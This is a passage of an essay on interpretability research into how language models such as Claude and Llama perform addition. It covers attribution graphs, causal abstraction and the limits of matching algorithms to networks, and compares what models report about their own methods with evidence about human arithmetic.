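Detecting a disturbance is very different from describing a method of addition. The closest evidence on arithmetic comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who looked for the information that newer Claude models are in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

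$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The formula measures how small changes in the first affect the second, averaged over a thousand texts. The researchers used it to rank the words that a model's current activity would tend to make it output, now or later.

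They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3²−2 while copying an unrelated sentence. As it copied, "nine" appeared near the top of the list in the middle layers and "seven" in deeper ones, though neither word was in the sentence. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4+17)×2+7 in one forward pass, 21 reached the top first, then 42, then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these numbers appeared in the layers that mattered for the calculation.

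A person who did this sum mentally would probably mention 21 and 42 too. But the list doesn't show how Claude got from 4 and 17 to 21. The listed words account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity, so the model could be doing a lot of processing that it can't put into words.

An experiment on counting shows that a model can use a number without having it ready to report. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line to determine where to start a new one. When it continued a passage, no character count appeared in the list, and changing the words for the count had no effect on its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65.

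Gurnee and colleagues did not ask Claude to describe its steps in these sums, so their results show only that it could have reported some intermediate values. Their method is also weak for small numbers, such as the 6 and the 9 in 36+59. Swapping one number word for another often failed to change the answer to a question about that number. Claude may handle small numbers outside the part of its activity that it can report, or the method may use the wrong directions for them.

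### Slow sums and fast ones

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe human introspection as genuine but "largely restricted to slow serial computations". They directly compare its limits with Claude's mistaken account of how it added, but note that researchers have not yet documented the similarity well enough.

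The contrast between people and Claude holds for 36+59. Most adults need several steps for this sum, and if they say they carried the one, they probably did. Children first learn the school method as spoken instructions, so they learn to describe it as they learn to do it. Claude gave the same description, but it had done the calculation differently, in one forward pass. However, this is a single exchange with an older model, and none of the newer experiments asked a model how it had added and checked its explanation against a traced circuit.

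The contrast is much weaker for 6+9, because an adult who says "I just know it's 15" can't describe a method. The adult at least admits to having no steps to report, whereas Claude described steps it had not taken. But people also invent explanations, as the experiments on opinions and choices show.

A model can describe its calculation more accurately when it writes out the steps as it works. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examined two-step problems such as finding $a$ when $a = 4+b$ and $b = 2+3$. It re-tested an earlier experiment in which probes read the value of $b$ only 50.5 percent of the time before the model started writing, but 95 to 100 percent of the time within the written steps. In the new tests, Qwen2.5-7B calculated $b$ from the 2 and the 3 as it wrote, although the tests could not rule out that it had also formed the value earlier. Because these written steps are part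 of the calculation, they describe it much better than Claude's explanation described how it had reached 95.

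## How far circuit studies can settle the matter

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the one when adding, but a traced circuit suggests that it did not. Any conclusion from this that people and models compute differently depends on the quality of the tracing and on having comparable evidence about people.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's maps of Claude, called attribution graphs, describe an imperfect substitute network that Ameisen and colleagues trained. With 30 million features, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, so by this measure it misses about a fifth of the layers' output. The error was 11.5 percent for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Even there, when the substitute ran without any correction, its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's only about half the time on a test that excluded the easiest tokens.

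For a single prompt, the researchers add back what the substitute model misses as error terms, so that its output matches Claude's exactly. The graph can't show where these error terms come from. The researchers also copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, which can hide the most interesting step. When Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer to the text of option B but did not show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct. This gap probably matters less for 36+59, where attention mainly carries the two numbers to the equals sign.

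A substitute can give the right output and still work differently from the original. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to predict how strongly switching off one feature would affect another. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.72. The team also made the same changes to activity in both the substitute and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

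Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as "existence proofs" and acknowledge that these are a biased sample. Addition is one of the better cases, because the researchers could chart each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums and test the two routes in Claude itself. Before they had those charts, they mistook the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents any total ending in 5. The difference matters because almost any method of adding could produce a feature for totals ending in 5, whereas the feature they had found is an entry in a table.

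The tool might also make a model look more like a collection of special cases than it is. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. An earlier study of the model's own neurons had found that they make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely. Goodfire found features that make larger numbers more likely, but several of the most influential hardly depended on the starting year. One feature had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, and another made multiples of 5 more likely.

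Goodfire selected these features using a single prompt, and more prompts might have given clearer results. But training encourages the substitute's features to activate rarely, which could favour narrow features, so the method may have partly produced Claude's lookup table. The method probably isn't the whole explanation, since Nikankin and colleagues found narrow rules in models' own neurons, without a substitute.

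Experiments on a model's own activity have other limits. To shift Llama's answers about months, Feucht and colleagues had to make its circles ten times their natural size. They think this suggests that the circles alone may not fully override the computation in later layers. The experiment shows that the circles can push an answer in the expected direction, but not that they determine it at their natural size. Such a large change may also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

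### Several explanations for one network

Even with complete access to a network, we may not be able to determine which algorithm it uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the same as addition modulo 2, where 1+1 wraps round to 0.

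A network could compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. In binary, 1+1 is 10, so adding two bits produces a carry exactly when both are 1. Only the first method therefore includes a step that detects a carry.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched its possible sub-networks and found 85 that still gave every right answer, then looked for ways to interpret each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron detects at least one 1 if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but two 1s if we set the threshold at 1.5. Choices like this gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network.

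The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under activation patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted sub-networks, each a possible explanation, rose from 38 to 910,000.

These numbers overstate the problem for arithmetic. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, and that difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how a network adds. XOR also has only four inputs, so there are few ways to tell two algorithms apart, whereas an account of Claude's addition has to fit 10,000 sums. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, and language models have to do far more with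 their neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks would have to show why. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Another response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets researchers predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only one. But if a human algorithm and a non-human one both fit, accepting both doesn't help us decide whether the model adds as people do. The last digit may be such a case, because a memorised table of digit pairs and a rotation give the same results.

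### When any algorithm fits

In causal abstraction, researchers match an algorithm's steps to a network's activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. If the network starts by adding the first two, some part of its activity should represent their subtotal. Copying that part from a run on 5+1+2 into a run on 2+3+4 should change the answer from 9 to 10, because the subtotal changes from 5 to 6.

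Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. If we change the network, run it and translate its activity, we should get the same values as when we run the algorithm with the corresponding change.

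An algorithm may match a model's computation only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) examines a version of GPT-2 Small that learned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. It compares five descriptions of what the model has added by a given layer: nothing, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. The paper proposes combining such descriptions where none is fully accurate alone.

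A more serious problem is that the translation can itself compute a step of the algorithm. Suppose a system adds 36 and 59 without using a carry, and stores both the total, 95, and the sum of the tens digits, 3 + 5 = 8. We could define its "carry" as the tens digit of the total minus 8, which is 1. To set this carry to 0, we would change the total to 85, and the system would answer 85, just like a person who forgot to carry. The match is perfect, but only because our definition calculates a carry that the system never used.

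Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task if there are no limits on how the network's activity is translated into the algorithm's steps. The network must be large enough to fit those steps. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activity that would produce it.

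The experiments went further than the proof because they included networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers had small language models complete sentences about two people, such as one in which Kristi finds a mango with Juana and then gives it to her. They tested an algorithm that keeps track of the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched the models' activity 100 percent of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. A linear translation, which in effect just rotates the activity, came close to a perfect match only after a model had learned the task.

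Allowing only linear translations would avoid this problem but miss any information that a network stores in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible a translation should be. However, their flexible translation failed on sentences with names that were absent from its own training data, so they suggest that generalisation should have a larger role in such tests.

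Geiger and colleagues reply similarly. They accept the proof and agree that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they argue that an algorithm explains a system's behaviour only if it helps us predict that behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If we think the child judges each pair separately and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child can't, our explanation was wrong or too general.

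By this standard, the artificial carry is a poor explanation. If a system relied on a carry, we would expect it to lose the carry sometimes and make errors on sums that need one. GPT-J's answers were off by 10 no more often on those sums than on others, so explaining GPT-J as carrying would predict its mistakes badly, even if some translation made the explanation fit.

The evidence from Llama is stronger. Feucht, Geiger and colleagues used linear translations with at most 16 directions. The circles they found in ordinary sums also worked for months, weekdays and hours, though only when amplified. A translation that only fitted the original sums would probably not have carried over to these other tasks.

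Geiger and colleagues also expect that the right limits on translation may differ between biological and artificial systems. That would complicate any claim that a person and a model share an algorithm, because researchers would have to justify one translation for the brain and another for the network. They also have to decide how much detail a description should include.

### Larger models and longer sums

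Most circuit studies of addition use models with a few billion parameters and sums of two numbers below 1,000. Feucht and colleagues warn that they cannot assume the mechanism they found exists in any model other than Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies included Llama 3 70B, but swapping single digits worked less well in it than in the smaller model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has also been studied, dates from October 2024.

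Some work from 2026 covers larger or newer models. *ADAG* automates the description of attribution graphs and includes results for Qwen3 32B, although the detailed ones for that model concern capital cities. It also tests the method on a mathematics dataset. Because the method traces a model's own neurons and leaves the model's output on the given input unchanged, it avoids the reconstruction errors of a trained substitute. Gurnee and colleagues followed intermediate results through Claude Opus 4.5 but did not trace how the model calculated them. No published study seems to have traced a sum from the operands to the answer in one of the strongest current models.

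We can't assume that these models add as Llama does. More training might replace an estimated carry with an exact one, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest, and a larger model could memorise more. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all transformers. Some small models resolve long chains of carries exactly, so the architecture doesn't force a transformer to rely on estimates, even if large language models do.

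### Unequal evidence about people and models

Geiger and colleagues ask what the sciences of the mind would be like if researchers could record and alter any activity in a brain as precisely as they wished. Researchers can already nearly do this with neural networks. They can repeat a sum thousands of times with one component changed, and no trial affects the next. To study people, they mostly have response times, errors, people's own reports, and brain scans that average over very large numbers of cells.

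Studies of people and studies of circuits describe arithmetic differently. "Counted on from the larger number" describes a person's whole process, but we don't know what each of the brain cells involved does. For Llama, researchers can describe 28 neurons and the direction each one contributes to. That description will look less familiar than counting, but a description of the brain cells of someone who is counting might look unfamiliar too.

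If psychologists could study Claude only as they study people, they would see it answer 36+59 correctly and say that it carried the one, and they might well conclude that it used the school method. If we could trace the brain activity of a person who really did carry the one, we might find many partial mechanisms involved in recalling that 6 and 9 make 15. Campbell's model of memory, in which similar sums compete, already suggests something like this. Part of the apparent difference between people and models may therefore come from comparing models' circuits with people's reports.

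At least part of the question may be answerable, because we can study errors in the same way in people and models. But so far GPT-J's unusual errors have been contrasted only with the column addition procedure, not with data from adults under the same conditions, some of whom might estimate.

Better access to the brain would not necessarily settle the matter either. Many philosophers and neuroscientists have argued that even unlimited recordings would leave us far from an explanation. The small transformers trained on modular addition support this view, because researchers can inspect every weight in these networks and still disagree about whether any of them uses the Clock algorithm.

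### Measuring both in the same way

The simplest fair experiment would compare errors. Researchers could give adults and models the same long sums, hard enough that both make mistakes, and have both write the answer from left to right without notes. They could then sort the errors by whether a carry was needed and by how close the carry was to a threshold, and check whether a model differs from people more than people differ from each other.

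A second experiment could test whether practice on one sum carries over to others. Adults who practise 4+3 don't get faster at 3+2. Researchers could train a model a little more on adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, then check whether it becomes more confident only on sums with those digits or also on sums with 7 and 8. Improvement on only the practised pair would suggest that the model looks up answers in a table, while wider improvement would suggest a shared procedure. Extra training isn't quite the same as practice, because it can change weights throughout the network, but Geiger and colleagues also consider the effects of further learning a useful test of an explanation.

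Brain damage is a rough counterpart to ablation. Dehaene and Cohen's patient, who kept a sense of size but lost exact arithmetic, resembles Claude with its feature for 6 and 9 reversed. Researchers could test patients and altered models on the same sums and compare the size of their errors. But the damage in patients is large, varies from person to person, and may affect language or attention as well as arithmetic.

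Recordings from electrodes implanted in patients' brains could directly test whether people represent numbers on circles. The totals 44 and 75 are 31 apart, as are 49 and 80, so on a circle with a period of 10, the two totals in each pair are one step apart. If people instead represent the last digit along a line from 0 to 9, 4 and 5 are neighbours but 9 and 0 are at opposite ends, so activity for 44 and 75 should be more alike than activity for 49 and 80. Researchers could run the same analysis on a model's residual stream, with the same limits on how they decode the activity. They would have to record activity before the person or model gives the answer, so that they didn't just measure the digits being spoken or written.

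Researchers could also test whether psychologists' tools can identify how a system adds. They could program transformers by hand to add by known methods, as Sun and Toneva did for another task, then give psychologists only the errors and a blurred record of the activity, and ask which method each network uses. If the psychologists couldn't distinguish adding in columns from combining a table with an estimate, then the failure to find Claude's method in people would be weak evidence that people don't use it.
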